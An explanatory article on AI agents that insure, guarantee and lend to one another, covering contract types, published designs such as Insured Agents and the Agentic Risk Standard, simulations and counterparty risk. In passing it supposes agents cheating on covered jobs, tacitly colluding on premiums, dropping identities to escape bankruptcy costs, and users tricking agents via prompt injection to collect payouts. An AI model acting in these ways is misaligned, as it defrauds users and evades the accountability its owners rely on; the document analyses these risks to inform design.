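# AI agents that insure and lend to one another: collusion, contagion and systemic failure

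## What it means for AI agents to underwrite each other

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal someone else has set. Some agents can now make payments and enter into contracts, and when an agent handles money badly, somebody has to bear the loss. Underwriting means taking on another party's risk of loss. The underwriter judges how likely the loss is, sets terms, and pays if it happens. Insurers do this, and so do lenders and guarantors in the wider sense used here. In mutual underwriting, members of a group cover one another's risks, either directly or through a chain of other members.

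Researchers have proposed systems in which all of those parties are AI agents, and hackathon teams have built small versions, but nobody has yet observed one running at scale. Most of what anyone can say about how such a system would fail comes from theorems, simulations and the record of human banks and insurers getting into trouble together, and the rest is conjecture.

### A thousand dollars and three agents

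In this invented example, an owner gives an agent, the trader, $1,000 to trade with for a month. The trader has a 2 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise returns the full amount. The owner pays another agent, the guarantor, to cover any loss. The expected loss is 2 percent of $1,000, or $20, so a fair premium would be $20. The guarantor charges $25. The extra $5, called the loading, pays for its work and for the money it has to keep in reserve.

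To avoid bearing a $1,000 loss alone, the guarantor pays $19 to another agent, the insurer, which promises to reimburse 80 percent of whatever the guarantor pays out. In a month with no claim, the guarantor keeps $6 and the insurer keeps $19. If the owner claims $1,000, the guarantor pays it and claims $800 from the insurer. After premiums, the guarantor loses $194 and the insurer loses $781.

Now suppose the insurer has no money left, perhaps because it covered many other guarantors who all claimed in the same month. The guarantor still owes the owner $1,000. If the guarantor has only $300, the owner gets that and loses the other $700 because an insurer the owner never dealt with collapsed.

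A party's exposure is the amount it would lose if another party failed to pay. The owner's exposure to the guarantor is $1,000, and the guarantor's exposure to the insurer is $800. Counterparty risk is the risk that the party who owes a payment cannot or will not make it. The owner has exchanged the risk of bad trading for counterparty risk, which is usually, but not always, a good exchange.

### Loans, guarantees, policies and bonds

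The guarantee is one of several contracts that could have served the same purpose. They differ in who pays, when, and what each side could lose.

| Contract | Who pays, and when | What each side can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The lender pays at the start; the borrower repays later, with interest | Lender: the unpaid balance. Borrower: any collateral it pledged |
| Guarantee | The guarantor pays the creditor only if the debtor fails to | Guarantor: the sum it promised, less what it recovers from the debtor. Creditor: the debt, if debtor and guarantor both fail |
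| Insurance policy | The policyholder pays a premium at the start; the insurer pays after a covered loss | Insurer: up to the policy limit. Policyholder: the premium, plus any loss the insurer does not or cannot pay |
| Posted bond | The agent or its owner locks up money in advance; the injured party draws on it after a failure | Agent: the bond. Injured party: any loss larger than the bond |

A guarantor promises to pay a particular debtor's obligation if the debtor defaults and can usually recover the money from that debtor, whereas an insurer pays when an insured event occurs and does not normally seek repayment from the policyholder.

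A posted bond is money already set aside, while a guarantee or an insurance policy is a promise that may be worth little when it falls due. Blockchain systems often call the bond a stake, and their software can take it away ("slash" it) after proven misconduct without anyone going to court. The drawback is that a $1,000 bond keeps $1,000 idle.

Actual designs combine these contracts. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a simulated underwriter sets both a premium and a collateral requirement for each request to release money. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (2026) combines loans with something close to guarantees. Sponsors with limited capacity back the borrowers, and if a borrower defaults, the chain of sponsors that created the exposure bears the loss. The paper's theorems establish this accounting but don't cover correlated shocks or cartels of sponsors.

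### Who covers whom

People use "AI insurance" for arrangements that have little in common financially. The most familiar is a human-run insurer selling cover to a firm that uses AI. The insurer may well use AI too. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes an "underwriting agent" that accepts or rejects applications for an ordinary insurance company. The agent tries to maximise premiums minus expected losses, subject to a limit on the capital the company puts at risk. It does the work of an employee, and the company bears the losses from its mistakes.

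In a different arrangement, agents underwrite other agents with outside capital. An agent decides whom to cover and on what terms, but investors or a company supply the money and take the losses. If ten traders fail, the investors lose money, but the other agents are no weaker than before.

Underwriting is mutual only when agents cover one another. The reserves behind each promise then belong to agents that are themselves at risk and rely on promises from the rest, so a bad month for trading also hurts the underwriters.

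Cover that starts with outside capital can become mutual without anyone choosing it, through reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy from other insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurers buy it to write larger policies, steady their results and protect themselves against catastrophes. If the insurer in the example passes half of its $800 to a fourth agent, and that agent buys cover from the guarantor, every buyer in the chain thinks it has moved some risk to somebody else, but part of the guarantor's loss comes back to the guarantor.

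### Why anyone would want it

A hundred traders like the one above, each with $1,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing it in a month, would lock up $100,000 if each had to post a full bond. On average, two fail each month. A shared pool of $7,000 would cover seven failures, and if the traders fail independently, eight or more failures happen in fewer than one month in a thousand. Pooling frees the other $93,000 for use, which is what people mean by capital efficiency. But if a single cause brings down all hundred traders, their failures are not independent, and the pool is $93,000 short.

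A credit line keeps an AI agent running and spares its owner from paying in advance for every small purchase. Bank of Bots, a US company that provides accounts and loans to AI agents, argues that an agent with an empty wallet stops working even if profitable jobs are waiting, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents*.

Underwriting also lets agents trade with strangers. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a human institution buying data can sign a contract, open a vendor account and approve invoices. An agent that needs a single piece of data cannot wait for these steps, and giving it an unrestricted company card would be reckless. If a third party guarantees the agent's obligations, the seller does not need to know anything about the agent.

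Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes letting agents with no assets stake their reputation instead of collateral. Reputation here is an on-chain score of past performance that falls if the agent defaults. This gives an agent a reason to avoid default as long as it wants future business, but it does not reimburse the lender if the agent defaults anyway. An underwriter can use reputation to help decide whom to cover, but still needs money in the pool to pay claims.

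### Who owes the money

An agent cannot be a debtor in law, so saying that the guarantor "owes" $1,000 is shorthand. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. Li draws on the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented.

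Gong applies the same rule to finance. The software may choose the counterparty and sign the transaction, but the customer or firm that delegated the job remains legally responsible. The guarantor's owner therefore owes the $1,000. An owner who set an agent to earn $25 premiums could face bills forty times as large for promises they never read.

Xu, who wants agents to be economic peers of humans, concedes that they have no legal status and cannot be sued. He proposes using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them when set conditions are met. A smart contract can enforce a bond or an escrowed payment, but not an unfunded guarantee, because it can only pay out money that somebody has given it access to.

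Even when the owner is liable, it can be unclear who will end up paying. An agent may depend on a model from one company, a wallet from another and data from several more, and suppliers can be liable as well as users. In July 2024 a California court let a case proceed against Workday, whose screening software employers use in hiring, on a theory that could make both Workday and the employer liable. Li adds that it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why, because the audit trail is thin and agents do not behave the same way twice. And if the owner is a company with no assets except the agent's wallet, or an unknown person behind a blockchain address, the creditor can probably recover only about as much as the wallet holds.

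### Telling the failures apart

Four terms need keeping separate.

- **Correlated failure** means several parties failing together because one cause hits them all.
- **Contagion** means one party's failure or distress causing another's.
- **Collusion** is conduct that keeps terms away from the competitive level through reward and punishment. It is tacit if the parties do not communicate.
- **Systemic failure** is a breakdown that stops the whole market from doing its job and harms people outside it.

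If ten agents install the same faulty update and all lose money that afternoon, that is correlated failure. Their losses would be the same even if they had no contracts with one another. Trout and colleagues cite a mild real case of an update going wrong, in which OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable in 2025, then reversed the change a week later when many users found it sycophantic.

If an agent is counting on a $1,000 guarantee and is ruined when the guarantor does not pay, this is contagion, because the agent would have survived had the guarantor paid. Correlated failure and contagion can also occur in the same event. If the faulty update ruins both a debtor and its guarantor, that is correlated failure, and the resulting ruin of a creditor who relied on them is contagion.

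Ten agents might all charge $25 because they use the same cost data. Sellers with the same costs tend to arrive at the same price in a competitive market, so identical prices alone don't show that the agents are a cartel. The test is how the others respond when one of them cuts its price to $23. If they match it or accept losing some customers, they are competing normally. But if the shared data understates losses, all ten are charging too little and will run short of money together.

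Ten agents each charge $40 for that same cover. Whenever one cuts its price to $30, the other nine charge $15 until it raises its price again. This is collusion, even if the agents never exchange a message. The expected loss on each contract is $20, so the nine are selling at a loss, most obviously to protect the $40 price later.

None of the four cases is systemic as it stands. Ten failures in a market of a million agents are routine. The failure would be systemic if those ten agents insured everyone else and businesses outside the market could no longer get paid or trade. Collusion may never become systemic, since agents can overcharge customers for years in a market that otherwise runs smoothly.

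Not everyone uses the word "systemic" this way. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace it to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire system or market, and they keep that sense of scale. Trout and colleagues instead sort risks by structure: single points of failure (one supplier everybody depends on), correlation (a shared outside trigger) and systemic risk (losses that arise from interactions between agents). By their definition, a small chain of defaults could count as systemic. That helps an insurer add up its exposures but is of little use for judging how many people are harmed.

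### What exists in October 2026

Payment technology is the most developed part. The x402 protocol lets software pay for things over the web. An agent requests a resource, the server replies with payment instructions, the agent sends a payment in stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), and the server releases the resource once an intermediary has verified and settled the payment. The protocol's governing body sits within the Linux Foundation, according to The Paypers' *Fireblocks rolls out Agentic Payments Suite for stablecoins*, which also describes wallets that let users delegate payments to agents within fixed limits. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a digital mandate showing what the agent may buy. Conventional payment companies are also building products for agents. In September 2026 Ant International introduced a business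 account from which agents can move money under set permissions, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports.

Systems for identifying agents are less developed. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain where agents can list themselves, collect feedback and have claims about their work validated. An underwriter would want this kind of record, but Gong cites two studies that found problems with the early registries. One found that many registrations were placeholders with no active agent behind them. The other found plenty of registration but little operation.

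Human-run insurance for AI exists but is small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to combine a safety standard, independent audits and liability cover, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, policies that neither include nor exclude AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Standard forms that let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Dedicated AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, one or two orders of magnitude below what Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need, and some exclude large outages at the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout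 works for AIUC, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so their account of unmet demand deserves some caution, though the exclusions and limits are easier to check.

Lending to agents has begun, but its scale is hard to judge. In April 2026 Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoins in its own wallet. No human was involved at that moment, though a human operator had already passed an identity check. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) calls the loan a "definitive inflection point", but neither it nor The Paypers reports the loan's size, its interest rate or whether it has been repaid. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026) lists a tool launched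 in February 2026 as "the first credit line for agents". That tool lets agents borrow through Aave, a blockchain lending protocol.

In both cases the agent is only the borrower. Projects with agents on both sides come mainly from hackathons. In ETHGlobal's *Credex Protocol*, some agents supply capital to a pool and others borrow from it, on a test network. ETHGlobal's *CreditMesh* comes closer to mutual lending. Each agent runs a ten-minute cycle in which it checks its funds, decides whether to lend or borrow, uses any borrowed money on an exchange and repays before the deadline. Another hackathon entry, on the developer site HackQuest, has more than 30 agents and has had real loans repaid on a blockchain, according to its builder.

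Insurance between agents is less developed. Published designs such as Insured Agents and the Agentic Risk Standard have not yet produced a market with a public record of claims and payments.

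## How agent-to-agent insurance is designed to work

Two published designs give enough detail to follow a policy from premium to payout. In Insured Agents, an insurer agent locks up money on behalf of the agent it covers. In the Agentic Risk Standard, an underwriter insures a single job and can demand collateral from the agent that does it. At least one agent, ShieldAgent, already advertises something similar. Its listing on HOL, a directory of AI agents, says it will grade other agents from their blockchain records, sell cover on their jobs and pay claims in stablecoins. Its scores for job volume, revenue and success rate are all 0 out of 100, so the listing is not evidence that anyone has bought cover.

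### Insured Agents

If every agent had to post its own bond, a capable agent with no money could not get work. Judging the work is also difficult. Software can often prove that a blockchain participant broke the rules, but Hu and Chen (2026) point out in *Insured Agents* that agents' tasks vary, are often private and involve ambiguous human preferences. They propose handing both problems to specialist insurers, which can be agents themselves.

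Suppose a service agent wants to handle $1,000 for a user. It applies to an insurer, which reviews its code, track record and safeguards and quotes a premium. The insurer locks a $1,000 stake in a public registry under the service agent's identity and signs a credential that the agent can show to users. The service agent may also lock a smaller sum, the deductible, which the insurer can seize after proven misbehaviour. In return for cover, the agent opens its private logs to the insurer but need not show them to anyone else. It might do this through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine.

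If the user loses money, they file a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer reads the logs and either pays or refuses. The user can contest a refusal by posting a further bond, which the insurer has to match, and a verifier then decides the case. If the claim is valid, the user receives compensation from the insurer's stake. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Few disputes should get this far, because an insurer that expects to lose saves money by settling.

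No single insurer is likely to understand every kind of failure, so Hu and Chen arrange insurers in layers. A safety insurer might test how easily someone can persuade the agent to ignore its instructions, while a financial insurer checks the limits on its wallet. A master insurer above them treats an agent with both certificates as a lower risk and posts the final bond. Hu and Chen do not say how the layers would divide a loss, and a specialist insurer that bears none of it has little reason to test carefully.

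### What the theorem establishes

Hu and Chen prove that everyone behaves well under three conditions. The agent is honest, the insurer pays valid claims and rejects false ones, and the user appeals only when in the right. Write L for the user's loss, G for the agent's gain from cheating, B for the bond each side posts in an appeal and F for the verifier's fee. The conditions are:

- 2L + B > F, to make an appeal worthwhile for a cheated user;
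- insurer's stake ≥ L, so that the insurer can pay;
- agent's deductible + value of its future business > G, so that cheating costs more than it brings in.

The proof works backwards from the last decision. A cheated user will appeal, so an insurer that refuses a valid claim will lose its bond, the fee and some of its reputation, as well as having to pay the compensation. The insurer therefore pays valid claims at once. The agent expects this and stays honest, because it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

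The first condition, 2L + B > F, comes from an accounting mistake. Under the rules, the loser of an appeal pays the fee, but Hu and Chen give a winning user a payoff of L + B − F, which charges the fee to the winner. They also subtract the user's original loss, L, when the user drops the claim but not when the user appeals, which is why the condition contains 2L. If the loser pays, appealing a valid claim always beats dropping it, and the condition is unnecessary. If the winner pays, the condition should be L + B > F. For a small claim with a $10 loss, a $2 bond and a $15 fee, Hu and Chen's condition holds, since 22 is more than 15, but the user would spend $15 to get back $12. The theorem still holds if the verifier charges the loser.

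The third condition does not include the insurer's stake, because that stake compensates the user and losing it hurts the insurer, not the agent. An agent that could steal the $1,000 and has a $100 deductible stays honest only if its future business is worth more than $900. If the agent can drop its identity and return under a new one, that future business may be worth almost nothing, and the deductible would have to exceed $1,000. The agent would then be posting a full bond, and the insurer would be locking up another $1,000.

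The stake may still deter cheating indirectly, because an insurer with $1,000 to lose has good reason to vet the agent, monitor it and require a larger deductible. Hu and Chen make this argument in words, but their model leaves out the cost of monitoring and the insurer's choice of how much to do.

In Hu and Chen's insurance model, the agent chooses either to behave or to cheat, and in equilibrium it always behaves. No user therefore has a valid claim, and the fair premium is zero. But many of the failures they cite as reasons for insurance, such as hallucination and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads), are not choices to cheat. A deductible cannot deter an agent from a mistake it does not know it is making, though it might lead the agent's owner to test it more thoroughly.

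The verifier in the model never errs either. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how well a real one might do. In their system, the company that provides an agent backs specific promises with its own money, for example that the agent will email only people on a given list. Software records what the agent does with its tools, and a program checks the record against the promise. On three benchmarks, the checks found at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8 percent when they changed the agents' software to record permissions and security-related actions in a structured form. About 7 percent of results were false positives in both versions.

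At the lower detection rate, the deductible plus the value of future business in Hu and Chen's model would have to exceed about 1.57 times the gain from cheating. That figure applies to rules simple enough for a program to check. It is harder to determine whether an agent negotiated badly or just had a difficult counterparty.

### Risky customers and careless ones

Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy cover and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. For example, a hundred traders might each want $1,000 of cover for a month. Fifty have a 1 percent chance of losing everything and the other fifty have a 5 percent chance. The insurer knows only the average risk, so it charges each trader $30. A safe trader's expected loss is only $10, so it may decide not to buy. If all the safe traders leave, the remaining fifty have an expected loss of $50 each, and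 the insurer loses an average of $20 per policy until it raises the price.

Moral hazard is the change in behaviour that insurance causes. The owner of a fully insured trading agent might replace its model with a cheaper, less reliable one, because the insurer would pay for the extra mistakes. Human insurers have long used deductibles, exclusions and premiums that rise after a claim to limit moral hazard. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz did much of the early work on the related problem of hidden information in markets in the 1970s.

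Hu and Chen expect both problems to be worse among agents. An owner can update a model, rewrite a hidden prompt or connect a new tool overnight, so an insurer may be covering a rather different agent from the one it tested. But an insurer with continuous access to the agent's logs might spot the change before anything went wrong, which few human insurers can do. Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger. Access to the logs also would not stop an insurer from colluding with the agent it covers.

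Some owners will look for gaps in the contract. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies a contract that charges a toll for each action with side effects, priced against a safe alternative. An owner could try to reduce the toll by splitting a large action into small ones or sending it through several accounts, so Chen's contract forbids splitting and adds up the exposure of everything under common control. A less obvious gap arises when a model produces an instruction the system cannot read. If the system then falls back on the safe action without charge, the owner of an unreliable model pays less. Charging a fee for each unreadable instruction reverses that incentive.

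Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a user might deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise and then claim the payout. Their system pays anyway, because they hold that an agent should follow its policy whatever a user types. This gives the provider a strong reason to build a robust agent, but until it does, anyone who knows the trick can take money from the reserve. A user who files a claim must also post a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails, so the bond discourages false claims but not claims over broken promises that the user caused.

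### One job under the Agentic Risk Standard

In the running example in *Quantifying Trust*, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. His assistant agent offers a 50-cent fee. The service agent asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement on those terms. Every later step must refer to a digital fingerprint of the signed agreement, so neither side can alter it unnoticed.

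The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow, where the service agent can see it but not spend it. Escrow cannot protect the $10, because the service agent needs that money before anyone can check the result. The service agent therefore asks an underwriter to back the release, and the underwriter agrees in exchange for a 20-cent premium from Andy and $1 of collateral from the service agent. Once both have paid and the assistant has signed, either Andy or the underwriter can release the $10 by signing as well. If the service agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can go ahead only after signing a statement that he bears the whole risk.

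The agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt to an evaluator. If everything is in order, the agent collects its $2 and gets its collateral back, and the underwriter keeps the 20 cents. If the agent lost the money in a way the policy covers, Andy recovers his fee and files a claim, and the underwriter reimburses him up to the policy's limit. If the loss is total and the limit is $10, the underwriter pays $10, receives $1 of collateral and 20 cents of premium, and so loses $8.80. On these terms it breaks even if one job in 45 fails.

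*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, who helped design the standard, describing its protection as "deterministic, not probabilistic". The settlement rules are deterministic, but Andy's payout also depends on whether the underwriter has the money. The standard makes a locked vault for claims optional, and without one the underwriter pays from its general funds.

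### Setting the premium

The standard leaves pricing to each underwriter. For its simulation, *Quantifying Trust* uses a simple pair of formulas:

collateral = s × M

premium = q × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ)

M is the money the agent will handle, q is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, and λ is the loading as a fraction of the fair premium. The share s that the agent must post as collateral rises with q along an S-shaped curve, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(q − m))), where m is the value of q at which the agent must post half and k sets the curve's steepness. With m at 20 percent and k at 10, one of the settings in the simulation, a $1,000 job works out as follows.

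| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral from the agent | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $142 | $17 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 |
| 40% | $881 | $48 |

The riskiest job has a lower premium than the middle one because the agent has put up most of the money itself, leaving the underwriter with less to lose.

The simulation runs 5,000 independent jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. Each user estimates the risk from 100 past jobs and buys cover if the expected loss is greater than the premium. Agents agree to post collateral 90 percent of the time when the amount is negligible and 10 percent of the time when it equals the whole sum. If an agent refuses, half the users go ahead without cover and the rest cancel.

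With perfect risk estimates, raising the loading from 0 to 1, which doubles the premium, cuts adoption from 44.6 percent to 12.6 percent. The insurance then reduces users' losses by 24 percent instead of 61 percent. Real demand might fall less steeply, because the simulated users care only about averages, whereas many people will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous one.

The underwriter does far worse when its risk estimates are bad, finishing at −67,483 when it misses every risk. Under the formula, an underwriter that puts the chance of failure at zero charges no premium, so 82 percent of jobs are insured for free. Those 4,100 jobs have an average of about 112 at stake and fail about 15 percent of the time, so covering them would cost roughly 69,000 before collateral.

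When this underwriter badly underestimates risk, users' losses fall by as much as 91 percent, the largest reduction in the simulation. But the simulation keeps reimbursing users after the underwriter's balance drops below zero, when many of them would have gone unpaid in a real market.

Both designs therefore depend on q, and neither explains how to estimate it. *Quantifying Trust* treats risk modelling as the main obstacle. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds the same gap in Insured Agents and similar proposals, which set out how claims are paid but leave the estimate of losses outside the contract. That paper tries to estimate losses from an agent's recorded behaviour, the setting it works in and what the customer stands to lose. Chandler Fang, founder of T54 Labs, which publishes the standard's code, told Lichtenberg that *Quantifying Trust* was a "first step" and that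 more specific risk models should follow.

### Why a fair premium is not enough

A single simulation run cannot show that an underwriter must charge more than the fair premium, though *Quantifying Trust* draws that conclusion from one in which the underwriter finishes at −1,412 with no loading and perfect estimates. At zero loading, the premium on every job equals the expected payout after collateral, so the expected profit is exactly zero and the final balance depends on luck. Job sizes in the simulation are very uneven, and by a rough estimate, which large jobs happen to fail could easily move the result by a couple of thousand either way. When the loading rises to 0.1, the final balance climbs by 4,831, which also looks like luck because a 10 percent surcharge on those premiums could not plausibly earn that much.

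The conclusion is still right, but the sound argument for it comes from ruin theory, the branch of actuarial mathematics that studies how likely an insurer is to run out of money. An insurer that has limited capital, charges exactly the fair premium for independent risks and never stops trading will eventually be ruined with probability one, however much capital it starts with. Its gains and losses balance on average, but a run of losses large enough to use up its capital eventually comes, and it then has no money to keep trading until its luck improves.

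A loading changes this. Lundberg's inequality, a theorem from the early twentieth century, limits the probability of ever being ruined to at most e^(−Ru), where u is the starting capital and R depends on the premium and the pattern of claims. For the trader with a 2 percent monthly chance of losing $1,000, at a premium of $25, R is the positive solution of 0.02e^(1000R) + 0.98 = e^(25R), or about 0.00044. Starting capital of about $10,400 then keeps the chance of ruin below 1 percent. At a premium of $30, about $5,900 is enough.

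The bound is the same whether the insurer covers one such trader or a hundred. Covering more traders brings bigger swings but also more loading to absorb them. This is the mathematical case for pooling, and it holds only if the traders fail independently.

### A simulated market of 300 firms

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 days of an insurance market. In it, 300 firms can buy cover from four private insurers and a backstop facility, each with its own capital. A language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to adopt AI and whether to insure it, while fixed rules set the quotes. Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent carry out about 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, and used a formula to convert its failures into monetary losses.

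The market ran three times with insurance and three times without. With insurance, an average of 84.4 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end, compared with 75.0 percent without it. The gap was much wider earlier, averaging more than 28 percentage points over the whole period, so insurance seems mainly to have led firms to adopt AI sooner. Four firms went bankrupt across the three runs with insurance, and 13 across the three without. Insurers collected $7.80 million in premiums on average and paid out $4.70 million, about 60 cents for each dollar collected.

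The fall in bankruptcies may depend a lot on how the language model makes decisions. Yuan and colleagues also ran the insured market with firms that followed fixed rules instead of using the language model. Far fewer firms bought cover, and an average of 4.67 went bankrupt, slightly more than the 4.33 in the language-model market without insurance. This comparison is only suggestive, because there was no uninsured run under the fixed rules. The finding that insurance calms panic after an AI failure is partly an assumption, because the rules that govern panic lower it directly when an insurer pays a claim.

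Yuan and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their simulation. In it, firms do not become careless once insured, and riskier firms are no more likely than others to buy cover. Insurers pay valid claims immediately, before the simulation checks whether a firm is bankrupt, although in practice a delay of a few weeks might bankrupt a firm short of cash. No fault hits all of an AI vendor's customers at once. Insurers are also protected from large losses, because they stop paying once their capital falls to a set floor, and the insured firm bears the rest. The simulation therefore offers some support for insurance against scattered failures, but it cannot show how a chain of insurers would collapse.

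### A full stake or a shared one

The theorem in *Insured Agents* covers a single transaction in which the stake is at least as large as the possible loss. If an insurer follows the same rule when covering a hundred traders for $1,000 each, it has to lock up $100,000, as much as the traders would have tied up by posting their own bonds. That is enough to cover every loss even if all hundred fail on the same day, but it saves the market no capital, because the insurer has only put up the money for agents that had none.

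If investors want a return of 10 percent a year on that money, a $1,000 stake costs the insurer $8.33 a month. Adding the expected loss of $20 brings the total to $28.33 per policy, so an insurer charging $25 loses money on average. If all hundred policies share the $10,400 reserve from the ruin calculation, capital costs 87 cents per policy and the $25 premium leaves a profit. An insurer that held a full stake behind every policy would find it very hard to compete with one that pooled, at least until many claims arrived at once.

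Hua and colleagues chose a shared reserve that backs every user's session. When a provider registers a promise, it has to deposit only enough for one payout. In their example, a reserve of 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) supports payouts of 0.1 ETH each, enough for ten successful claims. Later claims wait, in the order users filed them, until the provider adds money or an earlier claim fails. Hua and colleagues tested 16 claims across 13 sessions on Base, a working blockchain network. The test shows that the software can handle claims, but it was too small to show much about what happens when hundreds of users file at once.

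In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, the insurance pool belongs to the whole community. It receives a levy on agents' earnings and half of every stake taken from an agent for misconduct, and a human adjudicator must approve each payout. A wave of misconduct should therefore bring in money as well as claims, but only if the offending agents still have stakes to lose. An outage that ruins honest agents brings in nothing extra. *AgentCity* estimates that the pool will grow faster than claims, using what it calls "toy values". However, its printed calculation of the pool's balance works out to $900 per agent, not the $9 it reports. The estimate also compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the pool could cover a month in which most of the claims arrive together.

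Users of any shared reserve need to know how many policies it backs as well as how large it is. If a registry checks each policy separately, the same $1,000 stake can pass the solvency test for a hundred different policies, and the shortfall becomes apparent only when a second user files a claim.

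## Whether the underwriter can pay

A reserve that backs many policies may be empty when a claim arrives, so a policy is worth only as much as the underwriter's ability to pay at that moment. Its expected value is

loss × probability of the loss × probability that the underwriter can pay, given that the loss has happened

Suppose an insurer sells $100 of cover against an event with a 2 percent chance, and the insurer fails 1 percent of the time. If its failures are independent of the event, it can pay 99 percent of claims and the cover is worth $1.98. If it instead fails half the time when the event occurs, and never otherwise, its failure rate is still 1 percent but the cover is worth only $1.00.

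| When the insurer fails | Its failure rate | Share of claims it can pay | Value of the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | $2.00 |
| Independently of the claim | 1% | 99% | $1.98 |
| In half of the cases with a claim | 1% | 50% | $1.00 |
| In every case with a claim | 2% | 0% | $0 |

The insurer in the bottom row is solvent 98 percent of the time, but its policy is worthless. These figures assume that a failed insurer pays nothing. If it paid 40 cents on the dollar, the policy valued at $1.00 would be worth $1.40.

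Wrong-way risk is counterparty risk that is highest when the payment falls due. The clearest example among AI agents would be an insurer that runs on the same model as the agent it covers. If a flaw in the model makes the insured agent lose its money trading, the insurer may well have made the same mistake with its reserve.

Thompson (2007), in *Counterparty Risk in Insurance Contracts*, defines counterparty risk as the risk that the insurer is insolvent when a claim is made. An insurer's overall failure rate is a poor measure of that risk when the insured event is rare. If the event has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring, an insurer that fails 1 percent of the time could be insolvent every time the event occurs.

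### Why buyers put up with weak cover

A buyer who knew all this would pay about half as much for the $1.00 policy as for the $1.98 one. But buyers usually cannot see what else the insurer has promised. Acharya and Bisin (2014), in *Counterparty risk externality*, model the consequences in a small economy with a 10 percent chance of a bad state. Insurers will have 10 to pay with in the bad state, and each unit of cover promises 1. An insurer gets the same price per unit however much cover it sells, because nobody can see the total. If it defaults, it bears a bankruptcy cost proportional to the cover it sold.

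When that cost is 0.5 per unit, insurers sell about 11 units and pay 91 percent of what they promised. When it is 0.01, they sell about 548 units and pay 2 percent. Buyers expect this lower payout, so the price per unit drops from 0.30 to less than 0.01. In both cases buyers pay about 3.25 in total and receive 10. The loss falls on the insurers, who would have avoided bankruptcy by selling only 10 units. But each insurer still sells more, because doing so at the going price brings in more premium now, and in the bad state the insurer can lose only the money it has.

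An AI agent that can abandon its identity might face almost no bankruptcy cost, which would put it close to the 2 percent case. Its customers could do worse than the customers in the model if they assumed it would keep its promises.

An insurer can also weaken its cover after selling it. In Thompson's model, the insurer receives the premium in advance and invests it in liquid assets, which are available when a claim arrives, or illiquid ones, which earn more but pay out later. Illiquid assets become more attractive as a claim looks less likely, so if a claim does arise, counterparty risk is highest for the risks that looked safest. Splitting the cover among several insurers may not help, because each then has a smaller claim to prepare for and less reason to hold liquid assets.

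The published version, *Counterparty Risk in Financial Contracts* (2010), keeps a more hopeful result, that a buyer with a risky asset may admit the risk even though this raises the premium, because the insurer will then prepare for a claim. A guarantor agent could make the same mistake as the insurer in Thompson's model by putting its premiums in a lending pool that restricts withdrawals, but it couldn't do this with money locked up as a stake.

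Price competition can further weaken an underwriter's ability to pay. *CDS as Insurance* (2020) studies credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller covers the losses if a borrower defaults. Stable sellers become less stable because they have to match cheaper rivals' prices, and buyers who hold swaps only to speculate choose the less stable sellers.

Insurance for agents could have a similar problem because, in designs such as Insured Agents, the service agent buys the cover but the user collects the payout. If the insurer cannot pay, the user bears the loss, so the agent has reason to choose the cheapest insurer that users will accept. A full stake protects the user from this loss, but a shared reserve does not.

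A buyer could pay a third party to cover the insurer's failure, but *Entangled Financial Systems* (Zawadowski, 2013) suggests that buyers will purchase too little of this protection. In its model, banks hedge their investments through private contracts with one another but leave the risk of a counterparty's failure unhedged. Paying for protection would make both a bank and the banks that depend on it safer, but the bank considers only its own benefit. An earlier draft (Zawadowski, 2009) ties the result to markets where participants have a few large counterparties, each unlikely to fail.

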